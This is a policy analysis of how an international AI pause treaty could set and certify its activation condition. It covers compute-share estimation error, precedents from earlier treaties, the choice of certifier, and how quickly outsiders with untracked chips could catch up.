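Δs ≈ s(1 − s) · (Δa/a − Δb/b)

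Write ra and rb for the typical relative errors of the two estimates. If the errors are independent, their squares add, and the standard error of the share is

SE(s) ≈ s(1 − s) · √(ra² + rb²)

If a pause includes the United States but not China, with s = 0.8, ra = 10% and rb = 30%, the standard error is 0.16 × √(0.01 + 0.09), or about 5 percentage points.

Both error rates are guesses, but the estimates support them. Epoch estimates that Google's own chips have a capacity of almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. If that is a 90% range, the standard error is about 11%. For China, the range for smuggled chips alone implies a standard error of about 22% of the country's total. A further 20% error in the legal and domestic chips would bring it to 30%.

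| Measured share | Standard error if rb = 30% | Standard error if rb = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.9 points | 4.5 points |
| 75% | 5.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 80% | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 90% | 2.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |

(ra is 10% throughout.)

A 75% threshold is a particularly bad choice because estimates of the American share run from 72% to 78%, all within one standard error of 75%. Nobody could say with confidence whether the United States would meet the condition by ratifying alone. A threshold of 80% is better, but it is only about one standard error higher, so negotiators could barely measure the difference between the two.

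An early signer cares about the true share. Suppose its safe share is 73%, as in the earlier invented example where being overtaken by a rival is a loss of 400. If the certifier reports 75%, there is nearly a 40% chance that the true share is below 73%. If it reports 80%, the chance is about 9%. To be 95% sure that the true share is at least 75%, the certifier would have to measure about 82.5%, or about 86% to be as sure of 80%. The treaty should therefore specify whether its threshold applies to the best estimate or to the lower end of a range.

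The formula treats the errors in a and b as independent, but they aren't always. An error in the average price of an Nvidia chip would inflate or deflate both totals and largely cancel out. But if the certifier credits a participant with chips that have been smuggled into China, a is too high and b is too low by the same amount. Moving 660,000 H100-equivalents from a to b lowers the share by 3.3 percentage points of the end-2025 total, and moving 1.6 million lowers it by 7.9.

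The error is also lopsided. Epoch's range for smuggled chips extends 370,000 below the median and 940,000 above it. A large error is therefore more likely to be an underestimate of China's compute. If China is outside the pause, such an underestimate would mean the pause covers a much smaller share of compute than it appears to.

A higher threshold reduces the error in percentage points, but it doesn't make it any easier to measure outside compute, which determines what an outsider could train. At 95%, the standard error is 1.5 points, but only 5% of compute is outside, so the estimate of outside compute is still off by about 30%.

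### What inspections and registration would add

Governments that want a share condition would probably start by registering their own chips. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. Registration alone would barely improve the trigger's accuracy. If it cut the participants' error from 10% to 2%, the standard error at a share of 80% would fall only from 5.1 to 4.8 points, because most of the error comes from countries that haven't joined and won't admit inspectors. Halving the error for those countries instead would cut the standard error to 2.9 points.

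If countries outside the agreement refuse to have their chips counted, officials can still estimate the participants' share if they know from factory output how many chips have ever been made. They divide the participants' chips by that total. The standard error of the share is then s × √(ra² + rt²), where s is the participants' share, ra is the relative error of their chip count, and rt is the relative error of the total. At a share of 80%, errors of 2% for the participants and 3% for the total give a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Errors of 1% and 2% give 1.8 points.

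The concentrated supply chain makes this feasible. The records of TSMC and the three firms that make high-bandwidth memory would show how many chips they made and when, and inspectors could check those records against materials and electricity use. SMIC's production for Huawei would still have to be estimated, but it is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, so a 50% error in the estimate would add no more than two percentage points to the error in the total.

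Chips could also be designed to let others verify their location. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest among American policymakers in using location verification to catch smugglers. In one design, a server at a known place signals the chip and times its reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. The seller could require this feature before a chip leaves the factory, so it would also give some information about countries outside the agreement. It would not locate chips already in use without the feature, or Huawei's chips.

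Inspectors would be most useful for replacing assumptions with counts. An inspector at Horinger could see how many racks were in use and which chips they held, so the estimate would no longer need the 76% assumption. Small hidden sites would remain a source of error. A hundred sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each, all below the size that satellites reliably detect, would hold a total of 500,000, or about 2.5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. An error of that size is tolerable in an estimate of a country's share, although any one of the sites might still matter for enforcing a training cap.

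Registration and factory inspections would have to start before the pause, under the easier first-stage trigger suggested earlier. To keep the burden of signing low, states could declare their chips at that stage without moving them.

A condition that names the United States and China and applies the share only to other countries needs much less precision. The error in that share could still be large, since many untraced chips may be in those other countries. If the compute estimates for the states that have joined and for those that haven't each had a relative error of 40%, a share of 50% would have a standard error of 14 points. But the other countries together hold only 10% to 18% of world compute, so that error is at most 2.5 points of the world total.

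## Fixing the baseline and deciding who certifies the result

Drafters can avoid arguing about estimates on the day a pause is due to start by agreeing on national shares in advance and attaching them to the treaty as a table. Anyone can then check the condition by adding up the entries for the states that have joined, but the table grows out of date. Using each state's share at the time the question arises would account for changes, but somebody would have to determine those shares.

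### The quotas of 1944

The agreement that created the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, based its activation threshold on a fixed table of quotas. Under Article XX, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, the agreement came into force once governments with 65% of the quotas in Schedule A had signed and deposited their instruments. A member's quota determined its subscription and most of its voting power. Schedule A listed quotas for 44 countries, totaling $8,800 million, so the threshold was $5,720 million. The United States had 31% of the total, Britain 15% and the Soviet Union 14%.

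The Soviet Union never joined, but its quota stayed in the total, so the other governments had to reach the same target without it. They did so on 27 December 1945, when 22 states with about 77% of the quotas had completed both steps. Denmark's entry was blank because its government had not yet declared itself ready to sign, and the drafters left it out of the sum.

The same table was the basis for a second threshold. The Fund could not begin exchanging currencies until members with 65% of the Schedule A quotas had become eligible to buy them. A pause treaty could copy this by setting up the inspectorate at one threshold and starting the limits on training at a higher one.

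Freezing the quotas was easy because governments had bargained over them. Nobody could prove that France's $450 million was wrong, since it was the figure the conference had agreed. A table of AI compute would look like a statement of fact, and states would dispute it whenever new evidence appeared. The drafters of a pause could prevent this by calling the entries agreed weights, based on estimates but not subject to change when later estimates differed.

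### A frozen year without a table

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used a fixed baseline year. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 16* requires at least eleven ratifications, from states representing two-thirds of "1986 estimated global consumption" of the chemicals, for the treaty to take effect. Diplomats adopted the text after 1986 had ended, so no state could still change its share.

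The article had no table of national figures. According to a later UNEP report, each country had to submit its own 1986 data within three months of becoming a party. Official global figures therefore could not exist when the trigger had to operate, which is presumably why the drafters wrote "estimated". The United States, Japan and the European Community had all joined by the end of 1988, so a modest error in the estimate could not have changed the result. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed, according to a note to the treaty text on the Omani law site Qanoon.

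### Ballast water and the 35% line

The Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004 shows what happens when a condition relies on current figures and the total comes close to the threshold. Ships take on ballast water for stability and can carry invasive species between oceans in it. The convention was to take effect twelve months after 30 states with 35% of the world's merchant tonnage had joined.

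In November 2015 Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana joined, bringing the number of members to 47. A month later, IMO (2015) reported that its tonnage figures put the members above 35% "by a very small margin". Industry sources told Seatrade Maritime (2015) that the margin was 0.02 or 0.03 percentage points. Some of the data, which came from the private firm IHS Maritime & Trade, were unverified. IMO also knew that some members had gained ships and others had lost them since June. Secretary-General Koji Sekimizu ordered a check of every fleet as it stood when the three states deposited their instruments.

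In January, IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* reported that the 47 states had at most 34.56% of world tonnage. The check had changed the total by nearly half a percentage point. Until then, shipowners did not know whether they would have to comply from November 2016.

Finland settled the matter by joining the convention in September 2016. Its transport ministry's press release, carried by PortNews (2016), said the convention was close to its threshold and that IMO's calculation would decide whether it had been met. IMO (2016) then announced 52 parties with 35.1441% of world tonnage. Finland had 0.14%, according to Splash247's *Finland signs Ballast Water Management Convention, will enter into force in 2017* (2016), so the other 51 parties had almost exactly the required 35%.

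Ships are among the easiest things a treaty could count, because governments register them and officials measure their tonnage. Even so, the first total was wrong by almost half a percentage point. The standard error for a compute share of 80% is about five percentage points, so if the share only narrowly crossed the threshold for a pause, governments could argue over the result for much longer.

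### Building up before the baseline date

Freezing the baseline has a drawback if states can predict the date. The ozone treaties are the best place to look for evidence, because they capped each country's output at a percentage of what it had produced or consumed in certain years.

Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, estimated how producers of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols, responded to each other's output between 1958 and 1987. They treated the United States as one player and the other producing countries, mostly European countries and Japan, as another. Until 1974, the second group raised its output by 1.06 tons for each extra American ton. This response rose to 1.69 tons in 1975–82 and 1.78 in 1983–87, when governments were negotiating. Over the same periods, the American response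 to each extra ton made elsewhere fell from 0.84 tons to 0.61 and then 0.58. Auffhammer and colleagues calculate that these shifts added about 200,000 tons of CFCs in the run-up to the protocol, roughly 1% of all the CFCs the world had ever made.

That figure probably overstates the effect of the baseline. It compares the last period with the first, but nearly nine tenths of the change in the second group's response had happened by 1982, before negotiations began. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and the study suggests foreign producers were taking over a market American firms had left. A statistical test does find a break in 1983, but the model has only 30 years of data and two players.

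Developing countries had their own baseline, the average of 1995 to 1997, according to UNEP's *Annex A*. A chart in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *An Early Freeze to Stop the Warming* (2007) shows one unnamed country's CFC consumption rising just before and during those years. The agency, a campaign group, was arguing for an early baseline of 2007 for HCFCs, the chemicals that replaced CFCs. It estimated that factories in developing countries could make up to twice as much as they reported, which left room to inflate either output or the reports. University of Oregon's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I* records that the parties chose the average of 2009 and 2010 instead of 2007. This gave producers more than a year's warning.

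The clearest evidence of motive comes from HFCs, the next generation of refrigerants, which countries agreed to limit in 2016. Before the deal, China's group favored a 2020–22 baseline and India's group wanted a different one, according to the Centre for Science and Environment's *28th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016). China got the years it wanted. CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), an article in a Chinese trade journal, reports that some producers then sped up construction so their plants would be running before the baseline began and could win larger quotas. Chinese firms added capacity for 170,000 tons a year of the three main HFCs in 2019, though the article doesn't separate capacity built to win quotas from ordinary growth.

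The baseline left China room to expand. Its HFC consumption in 2023 was 85% of its cap, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, quoted by Cooling Post. This does not prove that producers inflated their figures, because the baseline formula also added an allowance based on the older chemicals.

States would have less to gain by inflating their entries in an activation table than by inflating their baselines under the ozone treaties. A higher ozone baseline let a state produce more, while a higher share in the table would only give it more say over when the pause starts. This advantage would be lost if the same table decided how many chips each country could keep, so drafters should set those limits separately.

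A government could still afford to buy influence. If Anyone Builds It puts the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025. At that price, raising China's share of the world's compute from 8.8% to 9.8% at the end of that year would have taken about 220,000 H100-equivalents, costing about $7 billion. A government might pay that if the extra percentage point gave it a veto.

Choosing a date that has already passed removes the temptation to inflate the baseline, unless governments guessed the date beforehand. The drawback is that inspectors can't see what a data center contained two years ago. But they can read the shipping records of the few factories that package AI chips, so a past date works better for chips than for most goods.

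### How fast a compute table goes stale

Fleets and economies change slowly enough that an old baseline table stays roughly right for some years, but AI compute changes too fast for that. If the world's stock keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales suggest, the chips counted at the baseline will soon be a small part of it. The table below applies that rate to the time three treaties took to meet their conditions.

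| If an AI treaty took as long as | Time to meet the condition | Compute that already existed at the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 10 months | 47% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20 months | 22% |
| Kyoto Protocol | Nearly 7 years | 0.2% |

Kyoto was able to use 1990 emissions in 2004 without absurdity. A compute table of that age would describe almost nothing still worth regulating.

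Governments would know in which direction an outdated baseline was wrong. Counting smuggled chips, China held 1.78 million of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it gained only Huawei's projected 2026 output while Nvidia's was added to the world total, its share would drop from 8.8% to about 6%, so Beijing would want the baseline fixed early. The United Arab Emirates is planning a huge campus in Abu Dhabi but would be almost entirely missing from a 2025 table. If it stayed out of the agreement, the table could show 95% coverage when the real figure was far lower.

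The rule that names the United States and China and applies a share only to other states makes this easier, because no table needs to cover those two. Capacity in the other states, including the Gulf states, changes too fast for a frozen table to be safe if ratification takes more than a year or so. Current figures are better for these states, but somebody must certify them.

### What a depositary can decide

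The depositary of a treaty normally announces when enough states have ratified it. Under Article 77 of the Vienna Convention (United Nations Treaty Series, 1980), the depositary keeps the documents, checks that each instrument is in proper form, and informs states when it has received the number of ratifications required for entry into force. If a state disagrees with how the depositary has done this, the depositary refers the question to the signatory and contracting states, or to the competent organ of an international organization.

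Counting ratifications is clerical work, and two people who do it carefully should get the same answer. It stays clerical even when the ratifying states must hold a given share of some total, as long as a fixed table lists each state's figure. The depositary of the IMF agreement was the United States government, which held the largest quota and had pressed for the Fund, but any other government could check its arithmetic against the quotas listed in Schedule A. Governments could also check the count for the Paris Agreement, because the climate secretariat had published the emission figures in advance.

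If the treaty uses current figures, the depositary has to exercise judgment. For the ballast water convention, IMO's Secretary-General had to choose which date's tonnage figures to use, decide whether the data were reliable enough and order more work when they were not. He could do this because IMO already handled fleet data. For AI compute, the official would have to decide how many smuggled chips are in China, whether a building in Inner Mongolia is running and how many Nvidia chips a Huawei chip should count as. Article 77 allows a treaty to give its depositary additional tasks, but the UN's legal staff have no way to answer these questions, and a wrong answer would stop some countries' AI industries while others continued.

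### Two pledges without an independent judge

The European Union's 2007 climate pledge shows what can happen when the party making a conditional pledge decides for itself whether others have done enough. In March 2007 EU leaders promised to cut emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, and to 30% below if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. They defined neither "comparable" nor "adequately". In 2010 the European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote that the conditions were clearly not met. The EU never adopted the 30% target, and no outsider had standing to contest the decision.

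Australia promised in 2009 to cut emissions to 5% below their 2000 level by 2020, and by up to 15% or 25% if the rest of the world acted strongly enough. In February 2014 the Climate Change Authority, an independent adviser to the government, concluded that the conditions for going beyond 5% had been met and recommended 15%, or 19% after counting a surplus left from the Kyoto period. The government, which had taken office five months earlier and was trying to abolish the Authority, kept the 5% target.

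The European case shows the weakness of a condition written in terms that no one can measure. Australia had an outside body willing to apply such terms, but its finding was only advisory. A conditional pause would need a numerical condition and a certifier whose finding starts the pause without a further decision by any government. The IMF agreement provides a small example of such a certifier. Once enough members had accepted an amendment, the Fund certified this in a formal message, and the amendment bound all members three months after the message's date.

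### How sure the certifier should be

A certifier working from estimates needs a standard of proof. It could approve the pause when its best estimate passes the threshold, or only when the lower end of a 90% interval does. The second rule leaves about a 5% chance that the true share is below the threshold.

The choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let D be the damage to participants if the pause starts when coverage is too low, and G the benefit they miss if it fails to start when coverage is high enough. If p is the probability that coverage really is sufficient, starting is better on average when

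p·G > (1 − p)·D, or p > D / (D + G)

A 95% standard is right for someone who thinks a false start is 19 times as bad as a missed one. If it is four times as bad, 80% is enough. Governments that fear being overtaken will want the stricter standard. People who expect an unchecked race to end in catastrophe, as MIRI does, will think a missed start is nearly as bad as a false one, or worse, and should accept something close to the best estimate. Statisticians can't decide how bad each error is, so the negotiators should write the percentage into the treaty.

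The strict standard also rewards secrecy. If an outsider refuses to admit inspectors, the estimate becomes less certain, which lowers the bottom of the interval and may prevent the pause from starting. The certifier can avoid most of this problem by estimating the world total from factory output, which doesn't require outsiders' cooperation.

### Four possible certifiers

No published AI treaty draft specifies who would certify that the condition has been met. The rules in this table are proposals, adapted where possible from the treaties above.

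| Certifier | Decision rule | Standard of proof | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN depositary | Adds up the entries in an agreed table | Valid instruments only | 7 days after a deposit | To the signatory and contracting states |
| New agency | Two-thirds of its council, acting on inspectors' findings | Lower end of a 90% interval passes | 60 days | To a conference of all members, which has 30 days |
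| Technical panel | Seven of nine experts | Lower end of a 90% interval passes, by two separate methods | 45 days | To a new panel, only on errors of data or method |
| United States and China jointly | Both sign the same finding | Whatever each government accepts | None that others could enforce | None |

**The UN depositary** is the cheapest option and the hardest to accuse of bias, but it is suitable only for conditions that depend on counting states, naming particular states or using a fixed table. It would also bring back the problem with Taiwan's instrument.

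**A new agency** could send inspectors and build up its own records. The draft on If Anyone Builds It would create one, with an Executive Council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and ten elected states would fill the rest. Each member has one vote, most decisions need a majority, and a quorum is two-thirds. If only ten members attended, six could carry a vote, and those six might all be states with no frontier AI to give up. The table therefore requires approval by two-thirds of the whole council.

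The draft treaty creates the agency, so the agency could not certify the treaty's own entry into force. It could certify only a later stage, such as the start of the training limits.

The draft sends disputes to the same council and provides no higher body to hear appeals. The IMF agreement let any member appeal a ruling by the Executive Directors to the Board of Governors, whose decision was final, and the Fund could act on the first ruling in the meantime. A pause could likewise begin while an appeal was pending, which would remove the reason to appeal merely for delay. The United States would risk losing 30 days of its lead over China, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months, but that would be a real but bearable loss.

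**A technical panel** would be quicker to set up and further from politics. The Montreal Protocol has used one for decades, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, but it only supplies estimates and scenarios, and the parties make the decisions. A pause panel would have to make binding findings, or it could end up like Australia's Climate Change Authority.

The panel's main weakness would be its data. The IMO depended on one private firm for tonnage figures, and most public figures on national compute come from one research group, Epoch AI. If all nine experts used the same figures, their checks would not be independent. The panel should therefore calculate the share once from factory records and again from customs records, and approve the pause only if both results meet the threshold. Even then, it would have little information about military-owned compute.

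**Joint certification by the United States and China** has the opposite strengths. Their intelligence services probably know more than any panel about each other's military data centers, and neither government would stop its companies because of a finding by nine professors if its own analysts disagreed. But each government would get a second veto, in addition to the one it has over ratification. Washington could ratify, take the credit and then decline to sign the finding. Its promise would then be as flexible as the European Union's 30% pledge, and other early signers would have no remedy.

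It would be better for the depositary to confirm that the United States and China had ratified, and for the panel to decide whether the other participants held half of the remaining compute. Either superpower could object within 30 days, but it would have to give the panel evidence, and the panel's decision would be final. A government that believed its rival was hiding a large stock of chips could still wait to ratify until inspectors had checked.

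The treaty should also fix the date to which the finding applies, as IMO did when it measured each fleet as of the deposits. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the world's compute rises by about 16% during a 60-day review, and a panel that kept updating its figures might never finish. If the panel misses its deadline, the condition should count as unmet, since otherwise a panel could start a pause by failing to agree. The panel should then have to publish its estimates, explain why it failed, and begin again with new data the following quarter.

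## How much compute can safely stay outside the pause

Suppose a certifier finds, accurately to within a point or two, that a pause covers 95% of the world's AI compute. The members' safety then depends on what an outsider could train with the other 5%, and how soon.

### The catch-up formula

Participants stop at some level of AI, and an outsider that keeps training will reach that level after a certain time. Let F be the size, in FLOP, of the training run behind the participants' best model. H is the outsider's capacity in H100-equivalents, and r is the number of operations an H100 performs each second, about 10^15. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so u is the fraction of full speed they reach in practice. The outsider needs

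T = F / (H · r · u)

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put world compute capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 5% of that stayed outside a pause, those 855,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization.

The size of a current frontier run is uncertain because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how long they train their largest models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, about half of them for research and training. A 100-day run on a tenth of OpenAI's whole fleet would use about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The examples below use a round 10^27 FLOP, which an outsider with 855,000 chips would match in 34 days. The true figure for late 2026 may be higher, since Longterm Wiki, a site that collects AI statistics, reports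 that training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year. A larger F lengthens every catch-up time in proportion.

The figure of 17.1 million H100-equivalents is now far too low. It was probably too low even for its date, because Stanford HAI's chart shows 3.9 million added in the third quarter of 2025 but only 0.5 million in the fourth, which suggests that some companies' numbers were still missing. Epoch AI's total of about 20 million sold, some 16 million in operation, is a better starting point. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world would have about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Five percent of that would be 2.5 million, enough to match the 10^27 run in 12 days.

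Even this assumed speed may be too low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that major AI labs now widely train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit numbers but faster to process. An H100 performs nearly 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so an outsider that trained this way would take half as long as estimated here.

### Training caps and the chips that could exceed them

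A pause with a strict training cap faces a harder problem than a pause that only wants to stay ahead. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found that four set a number for the largest run:

- Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP.
- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10^25, though as an example of the figures regulators discuss.
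- *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, has a limit of 10^27, a thousand times the cap in Miotti's model treaty of 2023.
- Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) has the same limit of 10^27.

The numbers differ so widely because nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues think setting the cap too high is a much worse mistake than setting it too low, so they chose one below the size of most recent leading models. A cap of 10^27 would hold the largest runs at roughly their current size.

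The next table gives the number of H100-equivalents needed to reach each cap in 100 days at 40% utilization. The last column shows how much of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents a pause would have to cover to leave fewer than that number outside.

| Proposal | Cap (FLOP) | Chips that reach it in 100 days | Coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 290 | 99.9994% |
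| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 2,900 | 99.994% |
| *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre | 10^27 | 290,000 | 99.4% |

No treaty could use the top two coverage figures as thresholds. A measured share of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, roughly 2,500 times the 0.0006% that the strictest cap would leave outside the pause. At 2025 prices, 290 H100s cost about $9 million, which almost any government and many companies could afford.

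Inspectors could not count on finding them, either. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no noticeable outside cooling. Three containers could hold enough to break the strictest cap. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 10,000, large cooling towers on a small building begin to look odd from above. The satellite test behind their 10-megawatt limit found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. They think even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out if the owner is trying to hide them.

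For this reason, Scher and colleagues don't rely on a share of compute. They enforce the cap by limiting clusters outside monitored buildings to 16 chips, because 16 H100s at 40% utilization would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The two plans with the higher cap also limit the speed of a cluster, *A Narrow Path* to 10^19 FLOP per second and Aguirre to 10^20. At 40% utilization, a cluster would take eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at the lower speed and less than ten months at the higher one.

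These rules bind only participants. No share threshold that negotiators could plausibly agree on would keep outsiders below a cap of 10^24, so a designer who wants a strict cap has to pair the trigger with measures that deny outsiders chips and detect the ones they have. Otherwise, the designer has to accept that some outsiders will exceed the cap and base the condition on whether any of them could catch up with the members.

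### Why the largest single outsider matters most

A 95% pause meets the share condition whether one state holds all of the 2.5 million H100-equivalents outside it or fifty states hold 50,000 each. The single state could match the 10^27 run in 12 days, while any one of the fifty would need 19 months.

Those fifty states would find it hard to combine their chips. Chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, which favors putting them at a single site, and the governments would have to agree on who controlled the resulting model. Neither obstacle is permanent. Researchers are developing ways to train over slower connections, and once one outsider has a model, it can give copies to the others. Where states already share military technology, a cautious certifier would count their chips as one total.

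At the end of 2025, 5% was about 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier lab was using 996,000. SpaceXAI used 615,000, and Anthropic had 1.19 million. A single country holding the whole 5% would therefore have had enough compute for a frontier AI company.

The largest site matters as well as the largest owner. Huawei's Horinger campus, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, would need nearly a year to perform 10^27 FLOP. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has more than ten times that capacity and could do it in under a month. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a site that seems unimportant when diplomats draft a clause can matter by the time the clause takes effect.

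A condition that requires the United States and China to join removes the two largest possible outsiders, but other large ones could remain. Under the rule that also requires states with half of the remaining compute, the other half could be 5% to 9% of the world total, or 2.5 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. A single fast-growing country could own most of that, so the rule needs a separate limit on how much compute any one outsider can have.

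### What better algorithms do to the catch-up time

The formula treats F as fixed, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Longterm Wiki estimates that efficiency doubles every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The eight-month figure works out to 2.8-fold a year, close to Scher and colleagues' threefold.

An outsider with few chips can therefore gain by waiting. If it waits w years before it starts training, the total time is

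w + T / 2.8^w

where T is the time the run would take with today's algorithms. Postponing makes sense for any run longer than about a year, because each month of waiting then shortens the run by more than a month. Take an outsider with 5,000 H100-equivalents. If it began today, it would need 16 years to perform 10^27 FLOP. If it waited 2.7 years, it could get the same result from a run of just under a year and finish 3.7 years from now.

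| Outsider's H100-equivalents | Share of 50 million | Time with today's algorithms | Time if algorithms keep improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500,000 | 5% | 12 days | 12 days |
| 500,000 | 1% | 58 days | 58 days |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 16 years | 3.7 years |
| 500 | 0.001% | 160 years | 5.9 years |

Cutting an outsider's chips to a tenth multiplies its catch-up time by ten if algorithms stay fixed, but adds only about 2.2 years if algorithms keep improving and the outsider is already small. Denying chips to a small outsider therefore delays it by a few years but doesn't prevent it from eventually catching up.

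The last column depends heavily on the pace of improvement. For the outsider with 5,000 chips, the range of 5 to 14 months gives 2.6 to 5.5 years. A pause would also change the pace. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods, and outsiders could no longer read the members' latest papers. If improvement slowed to half its current speed, the outsider with 5,000 chips would need about six years. But AI models already help with this research, and outsiders would still have those models.

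Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise the cap regularly as algorithms improve. The panel would use broad tests of ability and lower the cap whenever a model reached a known level with less compute than before. This would keep participants' new models from improving indefinitely, as they could under a fixed cap, but it would not slow non-participants.

### The capability gap and the time to build

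Direct comparisons of models suggest a short American lead. Finke assumes the best American models are about seven months ahead of China's, and Scher and colleagues give six months. The formula produces a much shorter time. China held about 1.78 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in 16 days.

The 16-day estimate assumes that every AI chip in China works on one run, with the data and methods ready. In practice, many companies own the chips and use them to serve customers, and developing a model also requires experiments, which Epoch AI found used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The seven-month figure describes ordinary competition, in which Chinese companies could also learn from American models as they appeared. A government that treated a rival's pause as its one chance to get ahead would probably need more than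 16 days, but could need less than seven months.

If the United States and China both stopped, Scher and colleagues estimate that the next outsider would be a couple of years behind, but only behind the present frontier. They add that nobody knows how far that frontier is from superintelligence.

An outsider that has money but no large data center must also build one. The fastest build so far took about four months, and Finke estimates 12 months for the quickest planned gigawatt site. Including a 100-day training run, the outsider would need 7 to 15 months, provided it could buy the chips. Finke therefore suggests a four-month notice period for members that want to leave. If the period were longer, a new rival could catch up while members were still bound.

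The catch-up time should be at least as long as the notice period for leaving the pause. If members need four months to leave and then 100 days to train a better model, an outsider that could match them in less than seven months might overtake them before they could respond. MIRI's draft treaty requires twelve months' notice, so its members would need a much larger margin.

### Breakout time

Nuclear negotiators have also had to turn a length of time into limits that inspectors can check. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to raise the country's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Inspectors can't measure breakout time directly, so the agreement mainly limited how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and how many kilograms of enriched uranium Iran could have.

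Some advocates of an AI pause would define it in the same way. They would start from the abilities they consider intolerable, such as carrying out AI research without people or helping someone release a new pathogen. They would then set limits so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from what the pause allowed would need a set time, perhaps two or three years, to build AI with those abilities. Members could lengthen that time by reducing the number of chips anyone may hold or by deleting the strongest existing models. If they kept those models, they would need tighter limits on chips for the same delay.

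A wide margin is advisable because each generation of AI models helps researchers build the next, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more. The last part of the route to a dangerous system could therefore go much faster than the first. A three-year target might leave only one year in practice, which would still give governments time to act, but a one-year target might leave only four months.

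Breakout time suits an activation condition better than a share does, because it measures what an early signer fears. But it is harder to certify, because experts would have to agree on which abilities are dangerous and how far away they are, and a government that disliked the answer could dispute it for years. The Iranian agreement suggests a solution. Negotiators could settle the time first, then use the catch-up formula to convert it into a maximum number of chips for any single outsider.

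| Catch-up time the members want | Largest outsider (H100-equivalents) | Share of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 160,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 year | 79,000 | 0.16% |
| 2 years | 28,000 | 0.06% |
| 3 years | 10,000 | 0.02% |

These ceilings assume a frontier run of 10^27 FLOP and algorithms that double in efficiency every eight months. They are based only on the time an outsider needs to match the members' models, so the breakout time is longer if those models are themselves still short of dangerous. Training in 8-bit numbers would halve the ceilings. The three-year ceiling is about the smallest that satellites could help to check.

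A low ceiling brings back the problem of vetoes. If the pause can't start while any state outside it has more than 79,000 H100-equivalents, every state above that number can block the pause by staying out. States other than the United States and China together hold 5 to 9 million. With Finke's four months of notice and a 100-day run, the ceiling could be about 130,000, but several countries probably exceed that already. To reduce this problem, the treaty could let a state meet the requirement without joining if it opened its large clusters to inspectors and agreed not to use them for training above the cap.

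### How much outside compute to tolerate

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt works only if it extends to every country. If a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, an outsider could endanger members who are years ahead just by reaching the dangerous level. On this view, the relevant measure is the breakout time of the most reckless outsider rather than the catch-up time.

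Taken literally, the strict view would require every state to join before the pause began, which would give each of them a veto. Scher and colleagues avoid this by relying on strict enforcement instead of universal membership. They think a determined coalition led by the United States and China could draw in or suppress the remaining developers. It would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment, impose sanctions and visa bans, and, as a last resort, disrupt dangerous projects. Their plan therefore depends on the United States and China joining and being willing to coerce everyone else, and disagreement about whether it would work is mostly about that willingness.

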